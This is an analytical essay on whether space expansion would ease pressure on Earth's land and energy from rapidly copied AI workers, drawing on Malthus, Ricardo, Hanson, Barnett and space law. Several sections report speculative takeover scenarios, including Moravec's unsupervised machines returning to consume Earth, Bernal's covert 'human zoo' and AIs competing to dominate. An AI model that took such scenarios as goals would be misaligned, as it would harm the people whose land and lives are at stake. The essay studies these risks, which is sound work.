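# Would expansion into space relieve the pressure of growing AI populations on Earth's resources?

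## Population growth, land rent and the resources at stake

Economists have asked since the eighteenth century what happens when a population outgrows the land that feeds it. The question now also applies to AI workers. They are software, so anyone who owns the software and a spare computer can run another one. The AI population, meaning the number of AI workers running at one time, therefore depends on hardware and energy and can grow without waiting for births or schooling. People hold nearly all the land, power supplies and mines that such a population would use. If firms can copy AI workers as fast as factories make hardware, what happens to those holdings? Does the answer change if the same firms could also build off-world industry, meaning mines, factories, power plants and computers outside Earth's atmosphere, including in Earth orbit?

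Space has far more energy than Earth and plenty of raw material, but whether expansion would relieve the pressure on Earth's resources depends on how population, wages and land prices affect each other. The theory of these interactions is two centuries old.

### Malthus's mechanism

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus compared the growth of population with the growth of food production. He took his rate of population growth from the United States, where land was plentiful and the population had doubled in 25 years. For food, he made what he thought was a generous assumption, that every 25 years British farms might increase their output by as much as they produced in 1798. Starting from a British population of 7 million, he calculated that there would be 14 million people and food for 14 million after 25 years, 28 million people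 and food for 21 million after 50 years, and 112 million people and food for 35 million after a century. He found the same problem for the whole Earth, where the ratio of population to food would reach 512 to 10 within 225 years.

The missing 77 million are never born, and Malthus was mainly concerned with the process that prevents their births. Suppose a country feeds its people comfortably, and their number rises a little before the food supply does. More labourers now compete for the same work, so the wage falls, while more buyers compete for the same food, so its price rises. Poor families put off marriage, and population growth halts. Farmers then use the cheap labour to break new ground and manure the old, food catches up, life gets easier, and the cycle starts again. Malthusian pressure is the tendency of a population that can grow faster than its resources to bid up their price and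 push its own income toward subsistence.

Some people gain from population growth. Malthus remarked that during the bad years farmers and capitalists were "growing rich from the real cheapness of labour". With AI population growth, many people would both lose and gain, because their wages would fall while things they own rose in price.

### Why copying is faster than breeding

The economist Robin Hanson applied the argument to minds on computers in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagined "uploads", working computer copies of particular human brains, which he later called emulations, or ems. A copy needs no upbringing or training, so their population could grow as fast as factories could make artificial brains and someone could pay for them.

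Hanson's example is an upload who practises contract law. Someone offers to fund a copy of her, and she agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can start in debt and pay off its own hardware. Even if most uploads refused, a few who accepted would be enough to push wages down. They would keep copying until the wage for contract law fell to about the lowest that any one capable upload would take, and by then that upload's copies would make up a large part of the profession. Total wealth would rise throughout, so ordinary people with shares or real estate could end up richer even as their wages fell.

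Hanson assumed that brain copies would come before human-level software written from scratch, but AI development has proceeded without brain copies. If anything, this simplifies the argument, because the owner of an AI model doesn't have to persuade a person to be copied. The owner gains by running another copy whenever its work is worth more than the hardware and power it uses.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that almost all em wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and paying for its utilities. He told Gizmodo that the wage would be the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training one em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to bring two good ems into competition. Because a million copies can share the cost of one education, training can add far less to an em surgeon's wage than to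 a human surgeon's. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), wages in the economist Pascual Restrepo's growth model similarly converge to the computing cost of replicating human work. The note adds that seeing, moving and handling objects may take so much computing that some physical jobs stay with people for a long time.

None of this yet involves land. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, brings it in with a standard production function:

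Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and AI together), K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land, which stands for anything scarce that investment cannot increase. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital double while technology and land stay fixed, output less than doubles and the wage is multiplied by 2 to the power of minus c, where c is land's exponent. With an illustrative c of 0.1, one doubling lowers the wage by about 7%. Ten doublings halve the wage and raise the rent on each acre roughly five-hundredfold.

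Barnett justifies the condition that the exponents sum to one with a thought experiment. If every worker, tool and piece of land were duplicated, so that there were two identical Earths, output would have to double and wages would stay the same. Expansion into space would likewise remove the pressure if off-world industry could add to land (W) as quickly as copying adds to labor (L), and if the new land were as useful as the old. Barnett does not expect this relief to last in the long run, since he counts the land of the whole solar system as limited.

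Technological progress is the main thing that could prove Barnett's prediction wrong or premature. AI workers do research too, and growth in A can outpace the crowding of W, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett thinks this could plausibly continue for many years after AI can do every job. He doubts it can go on forever, because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In an earlier model by Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages similarly rise at first, while machines mostly complement human labour, and fall once machines mostly replace it. Barnett's guess is that human wages have a one in three chance of dropping below subsistence within twenty years and a two in three chance within a hundred. This guess covers only wages. People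 could still live well on dividends, public support or charity, so it matters a good deal what they own and what it earns.

A common reply is that, because of comparative advantage, people should still find work in whatever they are least bad at, even if AIs are better at everything. But the theory doesn't guarantee how much that work pays. The forum post *What about the horses* also points out that textbook versions usually assume a fixed number of workers, whereas factories could build engines faster than anyone could breed horses. Human work may hold its value better where buyers care that a human does it, a possibility that the economist Alex Imas stressed in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. That would help people's wages but do little to reduce an AI population's demand for power and building sites.

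### Where the past fits the model

Malthus's record as a forecaster is poor. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a historian of Rome grants that his logic is airtight but faults nearly every premise. The model does fit some episodes. Wages in Europe were under pressure before the Black Death and often rose after it killed so many workers. But farming populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a better technique usually arrived before they reached the limit of what their land could feed. Societies could also improve in ways that calorie counts miss, such as by gaining clean water, pottery or tiled roofs. Birth rates later fell as countries grew rich. Forecasters now expect world population to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and farms can already feed that many.

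Barnett takes a darker view of the same history, in which wages stayed near subsistence for thousands of years before industry. The disagreement is partly about time scales, which change with AI. Human populations grew slowly enough for invention to get ahead, but estimates of how long an AI-run industry could take to double range from weeks to years. Birth rates fell because parents chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, and a firm has no comparable reason to stop adding copies of an AI while each new one is profitable. Governments could restrict copying by law, though Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and surveillance that is hard to manage. Invention and falling birth rates, which defeated Malthus's forecast, therefore offer less protection here, although AI research might offer some if it produced new techniques as fast as copying added workers.

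### What makes land earn rent

Land rent is what a site earns because of its location or natural qualities, beyond the cost of anything built on it. David Ricardo gave the classic account in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). If the same labour and tools yield 100 quarters of corn (a quarter was eight bushels) on one field and 90 on a poorer one, nobody pays for either while good land is free. Once the population has grown enough that someone has to plough the poorer field, a farmer can keep 90 quarters either by working that field rent-free or by paying 10 quarters in rent for the better one. Competition among farmers therefore sets the better field's rent at 10, though its owner has done nothing to earn it and the field is no better than before. If the need for food later forces farmers to plough a third field that yields 80, the rent on the best field rises to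 20.

In this comparison, Earth is the better field and space is the poorer one. As long as there is room in space for whoever wants it, no AI firm will pay more for a site on Earth than that site's advantage over the best free site elsewhere. If space is like a 90-quarter field, it will hold down rents on Earth, and landowners will get few tempting offers. If it is like a 5-quarter field, it will have little effect on rents or offers, however large it is. Most of the dispute over space is about which of these fields it resembles, how soon, and for which uses.

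Better technology also lowers rent for a while. Ricardo showed that if an improvement lets farmers grow the same corn on fewer fields, they abandon the worst land and rents fall, then rise again as the population grows and needs that land. More efficient chips and solar panels would likewise lower rents until the AI population grew enough to need the resources they saved.

Cheap AI products do not automatically make land expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one automated good and one good in fixed supply, such as land. In the model, the rent on the fixed good depends on total real spending in the automated sector, whatever the unit price. If people spend less on the automated good as it gets cheaper, they use the savings to bid for land. If they buy so much more of it that their total spending on it rises, they bid less for land. An AI population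 that needs sites and power for itself would add to demand.

### Energy, matter and location

The single letter W hides three things that Earth offers, and space can replace them to very different degrees.

Sunlight is a continuous flow of energy that, at Earth's distance, delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the Sun, according to the International Astronomical Union, or IAU (2015). Over the whole disc that Earth presents to the Sun, this comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, in line with the 173,000 terawatts (trillion watts) that the US Department of Energy gives in *Top 6 Things You Didn't Know About Solar Energy* (2016). Clouds and the surface reflect about 31% of it, according to BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)*. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts humanity's total energy supply in 2025 at just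 over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts.

| Flow of energy | Watts | Multiple of present human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 6,000 |
| Sunlight that strikes Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion |

Space could supply far more energy than Earth. Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. A large enough fleet of orbiting solar collectors, known as a Dyson swarm, could capture much of the rest. Even near Earth, a collector receives more sunlight above the atmosphere than on the ground. NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight* puts the average over the whole planet, night side included, at 340 watts per square metre, a quarter of what a panel in constant sunlight receives.

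Matter is a stock that owners can reuse, for example by melting down the metal in an old computer. Eight billion people have not come close to running out of ores. Industry can also transport matter, so whether Earth or space is the better source depends on the cost of mining, refining and hauling. Barnett's worry about food concerns matter too, since a large enough AI population could find the matter in farmland worth more as computer hardware.

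Location is different again, because nobody can ship it or make more of it. Ricardo wrote that even if land were unlimited and all of one quality, plots with "peculiar advantages of situation" would still earn rent. For AI industry, those are plots near power lines, ports, chip factories and other workers, all of which are on Earth today. Hanson expects fast-running ems to crowd into a few dense cities and avoid space travel, because journeys would seem so slow to them. People who own desert and people who own land beside a major data hub might therefore fare quite differently.

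Views on where this leads fall into roughly four camps. Some expect AIs to find space so much richer that they will move there and leave Earth to people. Others would use law to reserve all or much of Earth for people and keep most AI industry out, arguing that AIs would lose little by giving up such a small share of the Sun's light. A third group thinks AI industry will use Earth first, because the factories, grids and workers are already here, and that this could damage people's position before off-world industry is large enough to relieve the pressure. The fourth holds that expansion only postpones scarcity, because a population that keeps doubling will fill any finite territory. Malthus estimated in a later edition of his essay that life on Earth, if nothing held it back, would fill "millions of worlds" in a few thousand years.

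## The case that AIs will move to space and leave Earth to people

Some writers reverse Ricardo's comparison, treating space as the good field and Earth as the poor one. They point out that nearly all energy and matter lie off Earth. Machines need no air, water or gravity, and vacuum and constant sunlight suit them, while on Earth they have to cope with weather, corrosion, strong gravity and billions of inhabitants who make laws. These writers conclude that AIs with a free choice of sites will go to space, where they have more to gain, and would have little reason to bid for land that people own.

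The Irish crystallographer J. D. Bernal published most of this argument in 1929, before there were electronic computers. McCray (2015) explains in *Worldly Devils* that Bernal wanted people to leave the planet to escape its limited resources and unpredictable environment. Bernal was thinking of people who had replaced most of their bodies with machinery, but his reasons apply at least as well to AIs.

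### Energy and matter

Bernal wrote in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* that even if people used all the sunlight that reaches Earth, they would waste "all but one two-billionths" of the Sun's energy, a fraction close to the modern figure. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber similarly told a United Nations summit that AIs will realize that most resources "are not in our thin film of biosphere but out there in space", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017).

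The fullest recent version of the argument is in *The Limits to AIs*, which the chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude. Bardi estimates that the best solar sites on the ground receive an average of about 200 watts per square metre. A panel in orbit receives about seven times as much, and he thinks its practical advantage is closer to ten or fifteen times.

The argument from matter is weaker. Most of the matter off Earth is hydrogen and helium in the Sun and the giant planets. Earth holds about half the material in the four rocky planets, while the asteroid belt has only about 3% of the Moon's mass. The belt could still supply off-world industry for a very long time, but for an industry large enough to take planets apart, Earth would be a significant source of material. Earth's geology has also concentrated metals into ores. Bardi expects asteroids to supply iron and nickel and the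 Moon to supply silicon and aluminium, but he notes that copper is rare everywhere and leaves open whether AIs would find better mines elsewhere.

### Machines in a vacuum

For the first space colonists, Bernal designed hollow globes about ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids, which would hold air, make food and house perhaps twenty or thirty thousand people. Someone who had shed most of their body would need far less oxygen and food, and could live without the globe. Bernal concluded that space would be "more favorable to mechanized than to organic man".

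In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) called outer space "prime grazing land for machinery". He pointed out that the Apollo programme spent forty billion dollars to put people on the Moon, while the Viking programme landed machines on Mars for one billion. He imagined solar-powered robots in the asteroid belt that would mine ore, refine it and build more robots. Their numbers would grow exponentially as long as they built new machines faster than the old ones wore out. Human settlers might come too, but each would need costly life support, so the machines would multiply faster and leave people "behind in a figurative cloud of dust".

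In a 2016 talk reported in Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, Schmidhuber predicted that there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, but nobody has built one yet.

Bardi notes that hardware in the vacuum of space can lose heat only by radiating it, which takes careful engineering, and that high-energy particles damage circuits, so designers must add shielding and spare parts. He considers both problems solvable and sees today's plans for data centres in orbit as the likely start of the migration.

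### What it costs to stay on Earth

A post on the Hugging Face forum, *Advanced AI, Space, Life, Logics, Ethics*, lists the physical disadvantages of staying on Earth. Gravity strains structures, moisture corrodes them, and natural disasters threaten them. These problems are real, but industry already copes with them and still makes a profit. The energy needed to escape Earth's gravity matters a great deal for shipping Earth's metals into orbit, but much less for running a computer on the ground, which can send its results up by radio.

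People could make it much more expensive for AIs to stay on Earth. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes a world around 2050 in which robots run all industry and people live on the taxes that the robot-run companies pay. Only people can vote, and they write their laws into the companies' software. Taxes are a company's biggest expense, and they are especially high on large, dangerous facilities. Yet companies need such facilities for research, because they have to keep inventing products for human customers who are hard to please. So a company sends a small robot colony to an asteroid, where the colony grows into a research division and transmits new designs back to Earth.

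Moravec would also make people who want to become machines leave Earth. They would give up their legal standing as humans, including the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home in space. The result would be a "wild frontier" in space and a "tame Earth" where people live in comfort.

In Moravec's account, robots leave Earth because people's taxes make it expensive, not because they dislike it. He expects automated companies to look first for cheaper sites on Earth, in places too hot, cold, dry, poisonous or remote for people to want. Without the taxes, the same search for low costs could lead them to any profitable land. His tame Earth therefore depends on enforcement, as do later plans to zone the planet for people. He would require law-abiding companies to suppress outlaws, by force if necessary, and he suggests that this duty could grow into a planetary defence.

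Bernal also expected scientists and like-minded experts, perhaps a tenth of the population, to change their bodies until they became almost a new species. He thought one world might not have room for both kinds of people, in which case the altered ones would reduce the numbers of the rest until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. If space were colonized, the old mankind could keep Earth, though perhaps without controlling it. Bernal wrote that the planet might become a human zoo, "so intelligently managed that its inhabitants are not aware" that they are there for observation and experiment. He gave his general scheme of human development, or something like it, about an even chance.

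### How long Earth stays tame

Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile for *Wired*, recounts what Moravec thought would happen next. A company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division unsupervised in space, where the abandoned machines become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". They compete, turn all the nearby material into more machines and use all the available sunlight. They spread toward Earth and are eventually tempted to use the planet as well. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec told Platt. He expected the takeover to be swift and painless, and he thought the machines would later recreate people in simulations out of curiosity about their own origins.

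His other writings make similar predictions. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he argued that as robots spread, less of their territory would be undeveloped frontier, so success would depend increasingly on better use of the matter and space already available. A line from his book *Mind Children*, quoted on organism.earth, describes humanity as "usurped by its own artificial progeny". His later book *Robot* is a little gentler, suggesting, according to The Futurist (1999), that people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. He predicts a long, comfortable retirement for people, followed by the loss of their homes and farms. Moravec could be cheerful about all this because he regarded robots as humanity's children.

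Bernal also foresaw crowding in space. As the globes multiplied, they would compete for sunlight and asteroid material, until the pressure drove some colony to leave for another star. He did not explain why no colony would turn back to Earth, which would be much closer.

Schmidhuber relies more on what AIs will find interesting. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he writes that some AIs will stay fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", while most will care more about the opportunities in space. Curiosity would give some AIs a reason to keep the biosphere intact, but that reason would weaken as they learned more about life. He also expects many kinds of AI with conflicting goals to compete intensely. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that the laws of physics and available resources will determine which goals help AIs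 to multiply and dominate. If so, AIs that passed up a useful site on Earth could lose out to others that took it.

### "Most activity elsewhere" and "Earth left alone"

Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants faster AI development, often argue that the solar system is so big that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone, according to Yudkowsky in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He replies that the very rich do not hand out even tiny shares of their wealth on request.

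The one-line version of this case conflates two claims, that most AI activity will end up off Earth and that AIs will therefore not use Earth. The energy figures make the first claim very plausible, at least in the long run. But AIs could still use Earth for as long as it benefits them, just as a retailer that makes 99% of its sales abroad keeps its shops at home open while they make money.

Almost all AI activity could be in space while AI industry still took up a large share of Earth's land. Suppose, for illustration, that AI industry in space uses a million times as much energy as people use today, and AI industry on Earth uses a hundred times as much. Then 99.99% of AI activity is in space. If the industry on Earth runs on solar panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, and every site is as sunny as Bardi's best ones, the panels cover about 48 million square kilometres,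 nearly a third of the planet's land.

Schmidhuber's forecast about what "most" AIs will prefer has a similar gap. If AIs captured the Sun's whole output, a group that controlled only a billionth of it would have about 20,000 times the energy people use now, or roughly twice the sunlight that strikes Earth. Such a group could greatly affect Earth even if nearly every other AI ignored the planet.

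The argument that AIs will leave Earth alone because most of their activity will be elsewhere also assumes that the expense and risk of using Earth outweigh the benefits. The benefits include energy, ores and closeness to human customers, while the drawbacks include the price of land, construction, taxes and the risk of a fight. The assumption has to be true for every AI or company that could reach Earth, since a few exceptions could occupy a lot of land.

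Supporters could reply that the cost of using Earth includes whatever the same machines could have earned in space. If a solar panel earns ten times as much in orbit, even after the cost of getting it there, its owner won't put it on Earth. This is a good reply as long as space has good sites to spare. But Ricardo's farmers left the poorer land alone only until the better land was full, and machines that build copies of themselves could fill the better sites quickly. The reply also doesn't help much at the start, while launches are expensive and nearly all factories are on the ground. For Earth to be protected permanently, using it would have to be unprofitable, not just less profitable than using space.

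Bardi's essay shows how hard this premise is to do without. He begins with Georgii Gause, a Soviet biologist who in 1934 put two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* in one flask with one food supply and watched one of them die out. Species that depend on the same limiting resource cannot coexist indefinitely in the same place, but they can divide the territory. Trees usually shade out grass, yet grass survives above the treeline, where trees cannot live. Bardi expects AIs and people to divide the land in a similar way. Solar panels do best in deserts, where few people live, while cloudy forests, monsoon valleys and high latitudes suit people better. He estimates that 30 to 40% of Earth's ice-free land is bad for solar power but decent for people.

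Unlike trees beyond the treeline, solar panels still work under cloudy skies, though less efficiently, and Bardi accepts that AIs could cover those regions too. His forecast depends on AIs moving their panels to space, and even then he expects them to keep some mines and solar farms near the equator. People would keep the temperate and polar regions, but they would be fewer in number and short of minerals, and they might have to go back to farming. He also hopes that AIs will be merciful, in a part of the essay that he labels highly speculative. Even in this friendly forecast, AIs leave people most of the planet but not all of it, and they mine whatever ore is left.

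Natural conditions alone probably can't make Earth unprofitable for AI industry. Clouds and rust reduce a site's output without making it worthless, and better engineering can reduce the losses. People can impose much larger costs by taxing AI industry, refusing to sell land or defending it by force, but only on owners they can reach. Moravec's companies put their dangerous facilities in space because voters can tax them and other companies can punish them. The machines that the bankrupt company abandons don't pay taxes or answer to voters, and he forecasts that they will come back for Earth.

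## The case that Earth can be kept for people by law

Moravec's tame Earth depended on laws that people could enforce against companies within their reach. A more ambitious plan would make Earth, or a large part of it, a legal preserve for people, closed to most AI industry. It would work even if AIs never lost interest in Earth. It needs a rule that the strongest parties are willing to accept, and space helps because parties that can expand there give up less by obeying the rule.

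An AI industry that could use the rest of the Sun's light would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth's share alone. If that industry were close to using the Sun's whole output and still doubling every year, it would make up the loss in about a fiftieth of a second. Giving up Earth's material would be a bigger loss, but Earth has only about one part in 450 of the mass of the planets.

Yudkowsky's point that the very rich don't hand out even tiny shares of their wealth on request is a weaker objection to keeping Earth for people by law. Billionaires pay property tax because a government collects it, and they have less reason to fight a small tax than a large one.

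However, these sums are for an industry that can already use the rest of the solar system. A firm whose factories are all on Earth would have to close if it gave up Earth. A preserve costs the most in the early years, when people would first have to insist on it, and less as off-world industry grows.

### Moving heavy industry off Earth

In *The Colonization of Space*, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill (1974) proposed that people live in pairs of rotating cylinders, each about 4 miles wide and 16 miles long, built from lunar and later asteroid material. He thought that nearly all industry could leave Earth in less than a century if work began soon. The move would protect the biosphere from pollution and keep industry from upsetting the planet's heat balance. In his worst case, with population still growing at the rate of the time, emigration would reduce Earth's population from a peak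 of 16.5 billion to perhaps 1.2 billion in under thirty years.

O'Neill proposed no law to bring this about. He expected production in space to become cheaper than on Earth by the middle of this century because of constant solar power, exposed asteroid ores and cheap freight between colonies. He thought a first colony of 10,000 people could be ready as early as 1988 for about the cost of the Apollo programme, but nobody has built one. Even if he was right about costs, some industries might still be profitable on Earth, and a law would have to keep those out.

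Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, said in 2019 that Earth "ends up zoned residential and light industry", with polluting industry elsewhere, according to Axios' *Bezos dreams of our space future* (2019). Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos thinks that to save the planet we'll need to move* quotes him arguing that if energy use grows by 3% a year, people will have to cover all of Earth's land with solar cells within a few hundred years. This is about right, since with the same panels and sunshine as in the earlier estimate from Bardi's figures, the land would run out in about 195 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would run out in a little over eight.

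Bezos was still making the case in June 2026, when he told a Paris technology conference that the move should start with the Moon (Euronews, *Jeff Bezos at VivaTech*, 2026). But zoning needs an authority that can refuse a permit, and in 2019 he left the details to future generations.

### What the rules would have to cover

Most land already has an owner and is subject to a government and courts. Governments could forbid AI firms to build data centres or large solar farms on it, whoever owned it. The rule would have to bind sellers as well as buyers, since many owners would sell if the price were high enough.

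Nearly half of Earth's surface is ocean outside any country's waters, and Antarctica has no agreed owner either. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea leaves states free to build installations in that part of the ocean, within the limits of international law, so floating solar farms and computers could spread there without anyone buying land. The convention puts seabed minerals under an international authority, but the United States never joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

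Besides zoning, a preserve would need a limit on total energy use on Earth. Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as waste heat, which the planet must radiate into space, so an industry that stayed within its zone could still warm the other zones. The preserve would also need a rule about sunlight, because collectors in space could shade the planet. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires its members to respect each other's interests and to avoid harming Earth's environment with material brought from space, but it has no specific rule on shade.

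### Who may own what in space

The treaty also affects a preserve because firms that can't be sure of owning what they mine in space have more reason to stay on Earth. But if one country's firms can own nearly all of it, everyone else has a very powerful neighbour.

Under the treaty, no country may claim territory on the Moon or anywhere else in space, whether by declaration, use or occupation. The treaty doesn't settle whether a company owns the ore it digs up on an asteroid. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws under which it does, and Russia has criticized this approach, according to Pavlova and Klyuchnikova in *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities*.

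The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring space, also support mining. Jardine's *Lunar Takes #2* counts 76 countries that have signed them and 13 that have joined the International Lunar Research Station, a rival project led by China and Russia. Only five countries have ever landed on the Moon. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) points out that the Accords are non-binding and create no body to enforce them. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty has no court or police force either.

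A UN working group is trying to agree on principles for space resources. In October 2025 its draft included an optional clause under which extracting resources would not in itself count as national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists the clause among those on which members had not reached a common understanding. The group's chair, Steven Freeland, published a consolidated draft in September 2026, which *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes as still open to negotiation. The next full session is in April 2027. Freeland hopes for consensus that year, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*, but the principles will not be binding.

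The 1967 treaty sets no ceiling on the share of asteroids or sunlight that one country's firms may use. Any member can also leave it with a year's notice.

### How long such rules last

Antarctica comes closest to a working example of a preserve. In 1959 twelve countries signed a treaty that reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and suspends the territorial claims of seven of them. In 1988 the members agreed on a convention that would have allowed regulated mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. The members banned mining in 1991 instead, and the ban has held. From 2048 any voting member can call a conference to review the ban, though the members can lift it only if binding rules for mining are in force.

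Nobody has had much reason to break the Antarctic mining ban, because ore is far cheaper to mine almost anywhere else than under kilometres of ice. The ban has lasted while the ore it protects was worth little, which supports the argument for a preserve. Protection is weaker in the surrounding seas, which have fish and krill worth catching. Fleets still fish there under quotas, and the large Ross Sea reserve that governments agreed to in 2016 lapses after 35 years unless they all agree to renew it.

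Parks are a harder test because many contain valuable resources. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner et al., 2019) counted 3,749 legal changes between 1892 and 2018 in which 73 countries shrank protected areas, abolished them or loosened their rules. The changes removed about 520,000 square kilometres from protection, roughly the area of Spain, and weakened the rules on another 1.7 million. About 62% of the changes were linked to industrial-scale extraction and development.

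Most protected land stayed protected. Protected areas covered about 20 million square kilometres by 2018, so the outright losses came to a few per cent. Governments can also reverse a cut. President Trump shrank the Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by about 85% in 2017, and President Biden restored it in 2021. But some uses can't easily be undone. In 1913 Congress let San Francisco dam the Hetch Hetchy valley in Yosemite National Park, and the valley is still under water.

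People on Earth could tolerate losing a few per cent of a preserve each century. But the parks existed alongside a world economy that took decades to double. If an AI-run economy doubled in a year or so, governments might be tempted to give up protected land as often in a decade as they used to be in a century.

### Whether restraint can hold

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, doubts that governments could resist a fully automated economy. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that such an economy could double its output about once a year. He argues that if one American state bans the robots, they will go to neighbouring states, which will collect the profits. If the United States abstains and China doesn't, China will gain a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both abstain, they will have to stop every other country from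 building or importing the robots, and Binder thinks the temptation will persist and "someone would say yes." With output doubling every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production, including the production of weapons.

Binder discusses attempts to stop automated industry, whereas a preserve would only move it. A country that closed its territory to AI industry and built in orbit or on the Moon instead would fall behind only if its off-world industry grew more slowly than the industry it had given up. The objection is very strong at first, when nearly all growth has to happen on Earth. It weakens as off-world industry grows, because a country that broke the rule would add only one planet's resources to an already enormous supply. Governments could let industry grow on Earth first and clear it away later, but then they would have to evict the most powerful firms in the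 world.

Competition has overridden people's wishes before. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of early farmers, who were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. But the same land could feed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers tended to win fights over it, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Assadi argues that people could avoid being forced into such changes by competition with a world government, strong coordination between countries, or defences good enough for each community to ignore its rivals.

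Coordination has sometimes worked without a world government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved one spot along every day. The fishers policed the system themselves. Governments also limited CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

A preserve would be easier to police than the Alanya fishery in one respect, since a solar farm big enough to matter is hard to hide. But a cheat in Alanya gained only some extra fish, while a country that cheated on a preserve early enough might gain a permanent lead over everyone else. The CFC agreement is a better model for later. Manufacturers could give up CFCs because they had substitutes to sell, and off-world industry could similarly replace industry on the preserve once it was large enough.

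Binder also warns that people could lose influence over their own governments. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave citizens some hold over them. Rulers funded by oil can often ignore their people, and he writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". People might then have to ask for a preserve from governments that no longer needed them.

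### Earth beside a much larger economy

If the rule holds and AI industry moves into space, its owners could become far more powerful than everyone on Earth put together. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. He argues that a country could use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military power to seize unclaimed resources, such as the high seas and above all the sunlight that misses Earth. This would give it more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources, possibly without attacking anyone.

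Davidson isn't sure that one country could take nearly everything. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if its rivals anticipated this. But even a proportional split could make a temporary lead permanent. He imagines a country whose technology has given it 90% of world output. If nobody claimed space, its rivals would catch up once it reached the limits of technology and stopped growing, but it would stay ahead if it took 90% of the solar system first.

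Rivals might put up with this if the leading country could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. The promise would in effect make Earth a preserve, where everyone else kept their land while the leader did as it liked in space. The leader would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. For the same reason, people on Earth would have almost nothing to bargain with if the leader changed its mind. They would depend on the goodwill of a country with up to two billion times as much sunlight as they had.

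Weak countries can sometimes resist richer ones. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but that its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than this suggests. People on Earth might similarly be safe if conquering them took more resources than the planet was worth, and it wouldn't be worth much to a rich enough neighbour. But it is hard to be confident about this when the neighbour is billions of times richer.

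AI systems might also make the promise more durable. Assadi points out that they need not age or die and that their owners might reset them if their goals drifted, so a law they enforced could outlast any human government. Someone would have to give them the right goals at the start, and every major power in space would have to accept their enforcement.

A more direct remedy would be for people on Earth to own a large part of the off-world economy from the beginning. They would then have income and influence there as well as legal rights at home. Countries would have to agree on the shares while they were still close enough in power to bargain. The 1979 Moon Agreement calls for equitable sharing of the benefits from resources on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

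People could also try to prevent such a powerful neighbour from arising by limiting who goes into space or controlling what they become. Hanson objects to this on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He imagines someone on Earth who fears that space people will change, multiply and eventually dominate, and so wants to keep everyone at home until some authority can control the minds of those who leave. Hanson calls this kind of partiality "infertile" because evolution doesn't favour it and because it harms everything else people care about that a larger economy would help. He makes the same complaint about holding back AIs until people have complete control over them. He argues that our human descendants will also change radically, yet few people want to hold them back.

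A reader replied that after a few thousand years apart, the descendants of those who left might come back to conquer or enslave the people of Earth, or ruin them as a side effect of expanding. The reader saw this, rather than being outgrown, as the real danger.

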